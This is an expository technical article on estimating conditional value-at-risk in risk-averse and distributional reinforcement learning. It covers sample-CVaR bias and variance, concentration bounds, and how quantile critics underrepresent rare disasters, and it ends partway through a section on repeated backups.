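# Tail estimation error and overreaction in distributional and CVaR reinforcement learning

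## CVaR, quantiles and distributional critics

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Many problems discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps after the start by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below one. Most environments and many policies involve chance, so the same policy yields different returns in different episodes. Standard reinforcement learning optimizes only the mean of this distribution of returns.

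A policy with a high mean return can still lead to rare disasters. Risk-averse reinforcement learning therefore replaces the mean with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. A popular choice is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst α share of outcomes, such as the worst 5% when α = 0.05. The agent has to estimate this average from the few bad outcomes in its data, and an error in the estimate can make it avoid the actions with the best true CVaR.

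### Quantiles and CVaR

Higher returns are better, so the bad outcomes lie in the lower tail of the distribution. The α-quantile is the return below which a share α of outcomes falls (formally, the smallest x for which the probability of a return at or below x is at least α). Finance calls it value-at-risk. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define CVaR as the average of all the quantiles below that point:

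$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(R)\,du$$

Here R is the random return and q_u(R) is its u-quantile, where u runs from 0 to α. If returns vary continuously, CVaR equals the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses this simpler form as its definition, but it gives the wrong value when many episodes share exactly the same return.

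A small example makes the difference visible. An agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always returns −5. The risky action returns 0, except that with probability 0.001 it returns −100. Take α = 0.05. The worst 5% of the risky action's outcomes consists of the 0.1% that return −100 and a further 4.9% that return 0, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(\text{risky})=\frac{0.001\times(-100)+0.049\times 0}{0.05}=-2$$

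Every outcome of the safe action is −5, so its CVaR is also −5. The risky action has a better CVaR and a better mean (−0.1 against −5).

The 5% quantile of the risky action's return is 0, since only one outcome in a thousand lies below that, so value-at-risk does not reflect the disaster. The simpler definition of CVaR is little better. It gives −0.1 because it averages all returns at or below 0, which here means every return. The correct calculation counts only part of the probability at 0, which *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes as splitting the atom. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the theory for distributions with probability concentrated at single points in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

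The same two mathematicians had already found a way to obtain the quantile and the CVaR together, which Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, applied to investment portfolios. For returns, their formula reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)^+\big]\right\}$$

Here η is a trial threshold, which can be any number, and E is the average over all outcomes. The term (η − R)⁺ is the shortfall, which is the distance by which the return falls below η, or zero if it doesn't. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount, but it also increases the average shortfall in proportion to the probability of a return below η. Their effects on the formula's value cancel when that probability reaches α, so the maximum is at the α-quantile. For the risky action, η = 0 gives 0 − (0.001 × 100)/0.05 = −2.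 Thresholds on either side give lower values, such as −21 for η = 1 and −51 for η = −50.

Papers use the letter α in two incompatible ways. Here it always means the tail fraction, the share of worst outcomes that the objective averages over. Much of the finance literature works with losses and writes α for a confidence level, which is one minus the tail fraction. In the tutorial notebook *stochastic risk measures*, α = 0.9 refers to the worst 10% of losses, and the maximum in the formula becomes a minimum. Some papers use the finance term with the other meaning. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) calls α a confidence level but averages over the worst α share of outcomes. Which quantiles form the tail also depends on what the critic predicts. The critic in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts costs, so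 its CVaR comes from the upper quantiles. A reader can tell which convention a paper uses by checking whether the agent is more cautious when α is close to zero or close to one.

### The CVaR-optimal policy

Most of this work optimizes static CVaR, which is the CVaR of the whole episode's return as seen from the start. The CVaR-optimal policy is the one that maximizes it. Luo and Delage explain that static CVaR does not break down into a separate CVaR problem at each step, and that the best policy, unlike the usual optimal policy, generally depends on what has happened earlier in the episode.

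The threshold formula shows why. With η fixed, the agent minimizes the average shortfall of its return below η. An agent that has already collected far more than η can reasonably take a gamble that would be unwise in the same state if it had collected less. One remedy is to add a running total of past rewards to the state. Many methods omit this total and use policies that depend only on the current state, because these are simpler to learn. The example above involves a single choice, so this issue doesn't affect it.

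### Learning from the worst episodes

CVaR enters learning by two main routes. A CVaR policy gradient changes the policy directly, using only the worst sampled episodes. Tamar and colleagues derived the method and tried it on the game of Tetris. The agent plays N episodes with its current policy and sorts them by return. The return at position αN from the bottom (rounded up) serves as the estimated quantile, q̂. The update is then

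$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy, R_i for the return of episode i, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The inner sum points in the direction that would make the actions of episode i more probable. Its multiplier, R_i − q̂, is negative or zero, so the update makes those actions less probable, and most strongly in the episodes that fell furthest below the quantile. Episodes above the quantile have no influence at all.

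An ordinary policy gradient computed from only the bad episodes, without subtracting q̂, does not converge to the true gradient however many episodes the agent plays. Tamar and colleagues prove this and give a case in which the error is arbitrarily large. Subtracting q̂ makes the estimate converge, although it is biased when N is finite.

### Distributional critics

The other route goes through a critic, a learned function that predicts what return will follow an action. An ordinary critic predicts the mean. A distributional critic predicts the distribution. The modern form comes from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, who built it on the equation

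$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R+\gamma Z(S',A')$$

Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, R is here the immediate reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The sign in the middle means both sides have the same distribution. Training uses the critic's own prediction for the next state to approximate the right-hand side. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn from single steps without waiting for an episode to end.

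Bellemare and colleagues named their C51 algorithm after the 51 possible returns its critic uses. These returns are evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum that the designer sets before training. On Atari video games the limits were −10 and 10, so the values were 0.4 apart. For each action, the network outputs 51 probabilities that sum to one. CVaR is computed by adding up probability from the lowest return until the total reaches α, then averaging over that portion. In Space Invaders, the learned distributions put substantial probability on a return of zero for three actions that would fire too early and eventually lose the game. They kept this outcome separate from survival, whereas an ordinary critic would have averaged the two into one number.

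QR-DQN, introduced by Dabney, Rowland and colleagues in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), reverses this arrangement by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. For each action, the critic outputs N return values, each with weight 1/N and each estimating one quantile. The quantile levels are the midpoints of N equal slices of probability. With N = 200, the setting on Atari, they are 0.0025, 0.0075 and so on up to 0.9975, and the CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average of the ten lowest outputs. The method doesn't need a preset minimum or maximum return. The network learns its quantiles through an asymmetric loss, which penalises errors above and below the target differently.

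Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed list of quantile levels with an input. Given a state and any level between zero and one, an implicit quantile network (IQN) outputs the return at that quantile for every action. To rank actions by CVaR, the agent draws levels at random between zero and α (32 per decision in the experiments) and averages the network's outputs for each action. On six Atari games, an agent that ranked actions by the worst tenth of returns scored clearly better than the risk-neutral version in two games and somewhat worse in two others. These are mean scores, so they don't show how well the agent served the CVaR objective. The paper's tentative explanation for the gains is that risk aversion helps an agent stay alive longer, which many of these games reward.

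When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the agent cannot compare them one by one. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) trains a second network, the actor, to propose actions for which the critic's lower quantiles have a high average.

Choosing the action with the highest CVaR at every step can fail to produce the CVaR-optimal policy even when the critic is exact, so more data would not fix the problem. The rule solves a new problem at each step instead of optimizing the CVaR of the whole episode's return. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) reports counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which this rule reaches neither the optimum of that static CVaR nor the optimum of a dynamic CVaR, which applies the risk measure anew at each step.

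### Few samples and two kinds of uncertainty

Greenberg and colleagues train their agents on 400 episodes per update. In their driving task, where a car must follow an erratic leader without hitting it, α is 0.01, so the CVaR estimate uses only four episodes, while an estimate of the mean would use all 400. Even at α = 0.05 the tail holds only 20 episodes, and a larger tail may not contain the event that matters. In the example, 400 tries of the risky action produce a return of −100 only 0.4 times on average.

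Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment itself, such as the risky action's one-in-a-thousand disaster, and it remains after any number of trials. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove, such as not knowing whether the probability of disaster is 0.001 or 0.003. In the example, which action has the better CVaR depends on this probability. The risky action is better below 0.0025, the two tie at that value, and the safe action is better above it.

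A distributional critic describes only aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues stress that its distribution reflects randomness in the agent's interaction with the environment, not uncertainty about the environment. A wide predicted distribution therefore does not imply that data are scarce, and a narrow one may be based on only a few samples. Terminology varies between papers. The QR-DQN and IQN papers call uncertainty in the estimate "parametric", while Greenberg and colleagues use "epistemic" for variation in the environment's conditions and "aleatoric" for variation in the agent's actions, which is close to the reverse of normal usage.

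### What counts as overreaction

A risk-averse agent is supposed to give up some average return. Greenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which a short path to the target runs through a zone that a guard watches in 20% of episodes. If the guard is there, the agent receives a random penalty that averages 32 points. It also loses one point per step, up to 32 per episode. Over all episodes, the guard penalty averages 6.4 points, and the short path has the best mean return. But the penalty is exponentially distributed, which implies an average of about 76 points in the worst 5% of episodes, far more than the agent could lose by taking a detour. An agent that takes the long path is therefore optimizing CVaR correctly.

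Risk aversion can greatly reduce average return. Armengol Urpí and colleagues compared a risk-averse agent with a risk-neutral one in a simulated car task with α = 0.1. The risk-averse agent kept its speed low before reaching the region where speeding could bring a penalty, and its mean return was 48.0, against 79.8 for the risk-neutral agent. Its CVaR, which was its objective, was about three times as high, at 48.0 against 15.6.

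Overreaction is therefore relative to the CVaR-optimal policy. It includes both avoidance beyond what that policy would show and abrupt policy changes, when either is caused by a misestimated tail. In the two-action example, an agent that settles on the safe action because it has misjudged the tail is overreacting at α = 0.05. At α = 0.01 the same choice would be correct, because the risky action's CVaR would be 0.001 × (−100)/0.01 = −10. Someone who sees only the agent's behaviour, without knowing α or the true probabilities, can't tell these cases apart.

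## Bias and variance of CVaR estimates from few tail samples

The usual estimator of CVaR applies the definition to the sample of episodes the agent has played. When the sample contains few bad outcomes, the estimate tends to be too high on average and can vary greatly between batches of episodes.

### Computing the sample CVaR

Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, describe how to estimate CVaR for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown costs. When applied to returns instead of costs, the first two steps are the same as in the CVaR policy gradient. The agent sorts its N returns and takes the one at position αN (rounded up) as the empirical quantile q̂. It then averages the returns up to and including that position.

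Suppose N = 100 and α = 0.05, and the five lowest returns are −31, −12, −9, −7 and −6. Then the sample quantile q̂ is −6 and the sample CVaR is −13. If the worst episode had returned −81 instead, the sample CVaR would be −23, but the mean of all 100 returns would be only 0.5 lower.

If αN is not a whole number, the last return in the tail counts only in part. With 50 episodes αN is 2.5, so the two worst returns count fully, the next one counts half, and the agent divides the total by 2.5. The threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev handles this automatically once an average over the sample replaces the average over all outcomes:

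$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\eta-R_i)^+\right\}$$

The maximum is at η = q̂.

Published versions of the estimator give different results when several episodes share the same return. Troop and colleagues average every observation at or beyond the quantile. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, add up the same observations but divide by αN. Both papers assume continuous distributions, in which ties have probability zero, but ties are common in the two-action example. A hundred tries of the safe action all return −5, so all of them count as tail observations, and dividing by αN gives −500/5 = −100. Averaging every observation makes the same error as the simpler definition of CVaR, because it gives ties at the quantile too much weight relative to the disasters. The threshold formula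 avoids both errors, and all the calculations below use it.

### Why the estimate is optimistic on average

The direction of the bias follows from the threshold formula. For any fixed threshold η, the expression in braces is an ordinary average over independent episodes, so its expected value equals the true objective at that η. At the true quantile q, this expected value is the true CVaR. But the sample CVaR is the maximum over all thresholds, so in every batch it is at least as high as the value at q. Therefore

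$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big]\ \ge\ \max_\eta\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)^+\big]\right\}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$$

The estimator uses the same episodes to choose the best-looking threshold and to evaluate it, so its estimates, averaged over many batches, make the tail look better than it is. The estimate from a single batch can still err in either direction.

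If returns vary smoothly around the quantile, the bias is approximately (1 − α)/(2N f(q)), where f(q) is the probability density of returns at q, so it halves when the number of episodes doubles. For standard normal returns with α = 0.05 and N = 100, the true CVaR is −2.06 and the bias is only about 0.05.

Other risk measures have the same problem. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, study entropic risk, which is based on the logarithm of the average of an exponential function of the loss. They prove that the sample version underestimates the true risk on average. In their insurance simulation, the most risk-averse insurers still underestimated the risk significantly with 500 samples, because missing a few extreme losses badly distorts an exponential average. They also note that Monte Carlo estimates of risk, which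 are computed from random samples, generally tend to be too low.

### Two examples with 100 episodes

The bias can be negligible or very large, depending on what fraction of the tail consists of disasters. In the running example, the risky action returns −100 with probability 0.001, and its true CVaR at α = 0.05 is −2. The tail of a 100-episode batch contains five returns, so each disaster lowers the estimate by 20.

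| Disasters in the batch | Probability | Sample CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.48% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.06% | −20 |
| 2 or more | 0.46% | −40 or lower |

The average of these estimates is almost exactly −2. They have hardly any bias because the tail holds five samples and a batch almost never contains more than five disasters. But no single batch gives an estimate near −2. Most batches give 0, and almost all the others give −20, ten times the true value. The standard deviation of the estimate is 6.3, more than three times the magnitude of the true CVaR.

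This skew affects how the agent compares actions. The safe action has a CVaR of −5 in every batch, so the estimates correctly rank the risky action first in the 90.5% of batches that contain no disaster and wrongly rank it second in the other 9.5%. If the probability of disaster were 0.003, the risky action's true CVaR would be −6 and the safe action would be better. A batch of 100 would still contain no disaster 74% of the time, and the agent would then wrongly rank the risky action first.

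If the disaster probability and α are both changed to 0.01, disasters make up exactly the worst 1% of returns, and the true CVaR is −100. In a batch of 100 episodes, the sample CVaR is the single worst return. It is −100 if the batch contains at least one disaster, which happens with probability 63.4%, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is therefore about −63, which is 37 points too high. The errors don't cancel because too few disasters in a batch raise the estimate, while extra disasters cannot lower it below −100. The bias shrinks slowly with more data. The mean estimate is about −88 with 1,000 episodes and −96 with 10,000.

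An estimate that is right on average can still be a poor basis for decisions. *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails* (Pitera and Schmidt, 2022) uses a definition of bias that reflects this. A bank estimates the risk of a position and sets aside that amount as a reserve. The estimator is unbiased only if the position and the reserve together have zero risk, with the randomness of the estimate included. By this standard, the estimator in the running example is badly biased. If the agent sets aside its estimated risk as a reserve before taking the risky action again, the reserve is zero in nine batches out of ten, so the combined CVaR is −1.96, compared with −2 for no reserve.

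Pitera and Schmidt found that standard estimates of value-at-risk and expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) were systematically too low in this sense. The underestimation was worse with heavy tails, small samples and more extreme risk levels. It occurs even when returns are normal and only their mean and standard deviation are unknown. With ten samples, their corrected 1% quantile is 2.96 estimated standard deviations below the estimated mean, compared with 2.33 when the estimates are inserted into the normal formula.

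### The variance in large samples

Prashanth and colleagues split the sample CVaR into the value it would have if the agent knew the true quantile q, plus a remainder. The remainder comes from the error in q̂ multiplied by other small errors, so for continuous returns it shrinks faster than the rest as N grows. In large samples the variance is then approximately that of the average shortfall below q, divided by α²:

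$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid R<q)+(1-\alpha)(q-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha N}$$

The term Var(R | R < q) is the spread of returns inside the tail. It is large when the tail mixes mild losses with rare disasters, and the estimate then depends on which of them the batch contains. The term with (q − CVaR)² comes from variation in the number of episodes that fall below q. This number averages αN, which is five when α = 0.05 and N = 100, but a batch might easily contain three or eight. The farther the average tail return lies below q, the more each extra episode changes the estimate. Both terms are divided by αN, so a small α makes the estimate noisy even when N is large.

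For standard normal returns, α = 0.05 and N = 100, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is five times the bias and two and a half times the standard deviation of the sample mean from the same episodes. In the running example, the spread inside the tail contributes 196 to the numerator and the varying number of bad episodes contributes 3.8. This calculation follows the exact definition of CVaR, so the worst 5% includes only part of the probability at 0. Dividing the total by 5 gives a variance of 40, which matches the standard deviation of 6.3 above. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 would take about 4,000 episodes.

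An agent that doesn't know the variance of its CVaR estimate has to estimate that too. Agents commonly do this by inserting sample values into the variance formula, then report an interval of about two standard deviations on either side of the CVaR estimate. In 90.5% of batches from the running example, all five tail samples are 0, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval is just the point 0. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the true CVaR in fewer than 10% of batches.

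The formula fails in the example where disasters fill the tail exactly, because every threshold q between −100 and 0 maximizes the true objective, so q is not unique. For N = 100, the formula gives a standard deviation of zero with q = −100 and 99.5 with q = 0, while the actual value is 48.

Heavy tails cause a different failure. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) describes the weight of a loss distribution's tail by a number ξ, which is larger for heavier tails. When ξ is at least 1/2 but below 1, the CVaR is finite but the variance of the losses is infinite. The spread inside the tail is then infinite too, so the formula gives no finite error for any number of episodes. Every actual sample still has a finite variance, so the agent can compute an interval that looks reasonable but has no justification. When ξ is 1 or more, the CVaR itself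 is infinite. Bounded rewards and a limited episode length rule out infinite variance, but the running example shows that these intervals can be useless at realistic sample sizes even when the return is bounded.

### Guarantees for finite samples

Concentration bounds limit the probability that an estimate misses the true value by more than a chosen amount, and they hold for any N without a large-sample approximation. Brown (2007) proved in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* that for bounded variables this probability falls exponentially as the sample grows. He derived separate bounds for optimistic and pessimistic errors, and the bound for optimistic errors is tighter.

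Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) improved on Brown's bounds in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*. They work with costs, so a higher CVaR is worse. Their lower bound is always tighter than Brown's, and their upper bound was significantly tighter in most of their experiments. The upper bound matters more for safety because it limits how bad the tail could be. Brown's upper bound requires a continuous distribution with known limits at both ends, while theirs works for any distribution with a known worst possible cost. Their upper bound does not depend on the best possible cost. The paper wrongly said that it was the worst possible cost that didn't matter, which Thomas (2020) corrects in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. Their upper bound grows with 1/α, where α is the tail fraction, while Brown's grows with 1/√α, so Brown's can still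 be tighter when α is very small.

An agent cannot guarantee a lower bound on its CVaR from data alone, because disastrous returns may be possible even if none appear in the sample. Someone also has to specify the worst possible return.

Such a floor can be built from a standard inequality by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which compares the share of sampled returns below each value with the true probability. With N samples, the probability that the two differ by more than ε at any value is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). To obtain a floor, the agent moves ε of probability from the best returns in its sample to the worst possible return, and computes the CVaR of the resulting distribution. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) generalizes the idea of bounding one variable's CVaR by that of another with a similar distribution, and recovers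 the Thomas and Learned-Miller bounds as a special case.

With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 0.136. This is larger than the tail fraction of 0.05, so in the running example the floor is −100 whatever the agent has observed. To guarantee an error of at most 3, the gap between the two actions' true CVaRs, the agent would need ε = 0.0015, which requires about 820,000 episodes.

Much of this data requirement comes from an inequality that treats the tail like any other part of the distribution. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound on optimistic error for bounded losses in which the CVaR itself largely replaces the full range of possible losses. When disasters are rare, the CVaR is much smaller than this range. In the running example, the bound would guarantee an optimistic error of at most 3 with about 7,800 episodes. But the formula contains the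 true CVaR, which the agent doesn't know, so the agent cannot compute the guarantee directly from its data.

For unbounded losses, a guarantee on the CVaR estimate needs some assumption about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives quantile bounds that hold however heavy the tail is, because the size of the losses beyond the quantile does not affect the quantile. Its CVaR bound requires tails that shrink at least as fast as those of an exponential distribution. That bound limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true CVaR, which is pessimistic error. It does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true CVaR when the sample misses the largest losses.

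Prashanth and colleagues later bounded the error in both directions for the same kind of light-tailed losses. They point out that an agent choosing between actions needs both, since it can go wrong by overestimating one action or underestimating another. For small errors, the number of episodes in their bound grows with 1/α², although the large-sample variance has only one factor of α in its denominator. The 2020 PAC-Bayesian paper conjectures that bounds of this kind can be improved to match. If so, the current bounds overstate how quickly the required number of episodes grows as the tail fraction α shrinks.

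For heavy-tailed losses, Prashanth and colleagues discard any loss above a limit that rises slowly during sampling, which prevents a single huge value from having a large effect on the estimate. If the average of the loss to the power p is finite for some p between 1 and 2, the number of episodes needed grows with 1/ε raised to the power p/(p − 1), where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many episodes when p = 2 and eight times as many when p = 1.5. Discarding extreme losses makes the estimate more stable, but it also biases it further towards optimism because CVaR is meant to measure those losses. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a similar method to prove a bound for averages of heavy-tailed losses. The proof caps each loss, applies a standard inequality to the capped values, and accounts separately for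 the probability that a loss exceeds the cap.

These results show that the sample CVaR converges and how quickly, but they are hard to use as error bars. Troop et al. (2021) observe that many of the bounds for unbounded losses contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution. Kolla and Prashanth's bounds also assume continuous returns, so they do not apply to the running example.

### Why sample quantiles can jump

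The sample CVaR depends on the empirical quantile q̂, which can be unstable even when the agent's estimate of the return distribution is nearly right. Suppose α = 0.05 and the risky action returns −100 with probability 0.049 and 0 otherwise. Raising that probability to 0.051 changes only 0.2% of the outcomes, but the 5% quantile drops from 0 to −100. The CVaR moves only from −98 to −100.

Sampling error can cause the same jump. If the true probability of disaster is exactly 0.05, a batch of 100 episodes contains four or fewer disasters 44% of the time, so q̂ is 0 in those batches and −100 in the rest. The sample CVaR is also noisy, but one episode can change it by at most 20, compared with 100 for q̂.

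Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, analyse this instability for agents that maximize a quantile of the return. Their agent learns how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a small error in one of these probabilities can move some probability across the target level and substantially change the value of a policy. They measure the danger by how far the target level can fall before the quantile changes, taking the smallest such distance over all deterministic policies. In the running example, this distance is 0.049 for the risky action, because only 0.001 of the probability lies below the quantile at 0. If the disaster had probability 0.049, the distance would be 0.001.

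They prove that the distance limits every learning algorithm. In some environments, the agent's expected total shortfall from the best policy during training grows at least in proportion to one divided by this distance. Their remedy is to average the quantiles over a short interval just below the target level. If the interval extends down to zero, this average is CVaR. The average changes gradually with the return distribution, although the change can be steep if the interval is short. CVaR can also change steeply at small tail fractions, which is why the risky action's CVaR is −2 at α = 0.05 but −10 at α = 0.01.

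When returns are continuous, a small error in q̂ barely changes the sample CVaR, because the threshold formula is flat around its maximum. Tamar and colleagues point out that the empirical quantile is biased. This bias has more effect on the CVaR policy gradient, which subtracts q̂ directly from each bad return.

### Optimistic bias and overreaction

The sample CVaR cannot be pessimistic on average when the agent computes it from independent episodes of a fixed policy. Choosing between actions adds more optimism, which Sadana and colleagues describe as a second source of bias, the optimizer's curse. The option with the best estimate is often one whose estimate happens to be too high. If an agent compares two copies of the risky action, each with a true CVaR of −2, using 100 episodes for each, the better of the two estimates averages about −0.2.

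These biases alone would make the agent too reckless, because it would tend to underestimate rare disasters and prefer actions whose disasters it had not yet seen. Overreaction has to start from the less frequent errors in the other direction, such as the 9.5% of batches in which the risky action appears to have a CVaR of −20 or worse. But an agent that drew a fresh batch for every decision would usually recover at once, since the next batch has a 90.5% chance of containing no disaster. Noise in the sample CVaR can therefore explain why such an agent switches abruptly to the safe action, but not why it would stay there. Lasting avoidance of the risky action requires another mechanism that preserves pessimistic errors or gives them more influence than optimistic ones.

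## How distributional critics misjudge rare outcomes

Unlike an agent that draws a fresh batch for every decision, a distributional critic keeps its estimates from one update to the next, so it could preserve a pessimistic error for a long time. But many of its errors about rare disasters are optimistic, because a critic with a limited number of outputs can fail to represent such events at all. Some errors shrink with more data, but others remain however long the agent trains.

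### One quantile update

In QR-DQN, let z be the critic's output for the quantile level τ, and let y be a sampled target. The target is either a complete return or a reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The quantile loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y-z)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-z) & \text{if } y\ge z\\ (1-\tau)\,(z-y) & \text{if } y<z\end{cases}$$

and one gradient step on this loss changes the output to

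$$z\leftarrow z+\lambda\big(\tau-\mathbf 1\{y<z\}\big)$$

Here λ is the step size, and the last term is one if the target is below the output and zero otherwise. When the target comes from the critic's own predictions, the method is called quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD). *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) analyzes QTD for critics that store a separate entry for each state.

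At τ = 0.01, a target below the critic's output z lowers z by 0.99 of a step, and any other target raises it by 0.01 of a step. Undoing the effect of one catastrophic target therefore takes 99 ordinary ones. The two movements balance when 1% of targets lie below z, which makes z the 0.01-quantile.

The size of the step doesn't depend on how far y lies below z, so returns of −10 and −10,000 lower an output of 0 by the same amount. Suppose that 2% of returns are −100 and the rest are 0, so that the true 0.01-quantile is −100. With λ = 0.1, an output that starts at 0 falls by only 0.001 per sample on average, so it takes about 100,000 samples, including about 2,000 returns of −100, to reach −100. An ordinary critic with the same step size would lower its estimate of the mean by 10 after the first return of −100.

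Small steps prevent any single extreme return from throwing the estimate far off. Rowland and colleagues use this property to prove convergence under weaker assumptions than those in the usual proofs for ordinary temporal-difference learning. But the output adjusts quickly to the frequency of disasters and slowly to their severity. Two disasters in quick succession lower it by almost two full steps, whether they are mild or severe. These step counts hold exactly only for a table, because in a deep network the outputs share parameters and the optimiser rescales the gradients.

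### The Huber loss and the centre of the distribution

The quantile loss has a kink at zero, and Dabney and colleagues suspected that this might limit the performance of neural networks. Their quantile Huber loss smooths it:

$$\rho^\kappa_\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{u<0\}\big|\times\begin{cases}\tfrac12u^2 & \text{if } |u|\le\kappa\\ \kappa\,(|u|-\tfrac12\kappa) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

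where u = y − z and κ is a threshold, usually 1. Across 57 Atari games, the smoothed loss raised the median of the best scores from 199% to 211% of the human baseline. Those agents chose actions by the mean of the distribution, so the scores don't show what happened to the tail.

The quantile Huber loss is quadratic for errors smaller than κ, so the size of those errors affects the estimate and pulls low quantiles up towards the bulk of the returns. Suppose the return is −1 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. The 0.01-quantile is −1, but the estimate that minimises the loss for that quantile with κ = 1 is −0.67.

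Repeated backups (rounds of bootstrapping) compound this error. Suppose a chain of states ends in a reward of −2 or 2 with equal probability, with no other rewards and no discounting. A critic with two outputs, at quantile levels 0.25 and 0.75, should give −2 and 2 in every state. With the Huber loss, it gives −1.67 and 1.67 in the last state before the reward, −1.33 and 1.33 in the state before that, and −0.33 and 0.33 in the fifth state from the end. Each further backup halves the outputs' distance from the mean.

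Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar collapse with IQN. They used a four-state chain with one action, deterministic transitions, and a single reward drawn from an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −2 and 2. IQN learned too narrow a distribution for the first state. They attribute this to the finite set of quantiles, which doesn't contain enough information to compute the preceding state's quantiles exactly, and to the Huber loss, which adds its own distortion. In a deterministic chain without intermediate rewards, exact quantile regression would copy the distribution backwards, so the Huber loss is the more likely cause here.

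The size of the effect depends on the units of reward. In the two-output example, each backup moves an output by at most a third of a point, which would hardly matter if the final reward were −100 or 100. Zhang and colleagues counteract the collapse by adding to each target a term that lowers low quantiles and raises high ones without changing the mean. In one version, the term is ε(2τ − 1), where ε shrinks during training. It depends only on the quantile level and the stage of training, so it widens the distribution whether or not the agent has seen any disasters.

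### The resolution limit

Dabney and colleagues used 32 quantiles in a test on a small gridworld. The two lowest quantile levels are therefore 1/64 (about 0.016) and 3/64 (about 0.047). CVaR at α = 0.05 depends only on these two outputs, and the second gets 60% as much weight as the first because the 5% tail ends partway through the slice of probability that the second represents. A disaster with a probability below 1/64 does not change any of the outputs.

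In the running example, the disaster's probability of 0.001 is too low for a critic with 32 outputs to represent, and also for one with 200, whose lowest level is 0.0025. Both critics learn a value of 0 for every output, so they estimate the risky action's CVaR as 0 instead of −2. This optimistic error is harmless here because the risky action ranks above the safe one either way. If the disaster had probability 0.01, the true CVaR would be −20, but the critic with 32 outputs would still estimate it as 0, and the agent would wrongly choose the risky action.

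Dabney and colleagues note that using more quantiles makes the critic better at distinguishing low-probability events. Their gridworld test measured the average gap between corresponding quantiles of the learned and true distributions. Missing a rare disaster barely changes this average, so the test could not show how much a critic misses. For the risky action, the average gap is 0.1, while the error in CVaR is 2.

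### How repeated backups lose a disaster

The loss becomes much more serious when an episode has many steps. Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each step has a 0.001 probability of a disaster that gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, and there is no discounting. The probability of a disaster in an episode is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, so the worst 5% of episodes all return −100 and the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is −100.

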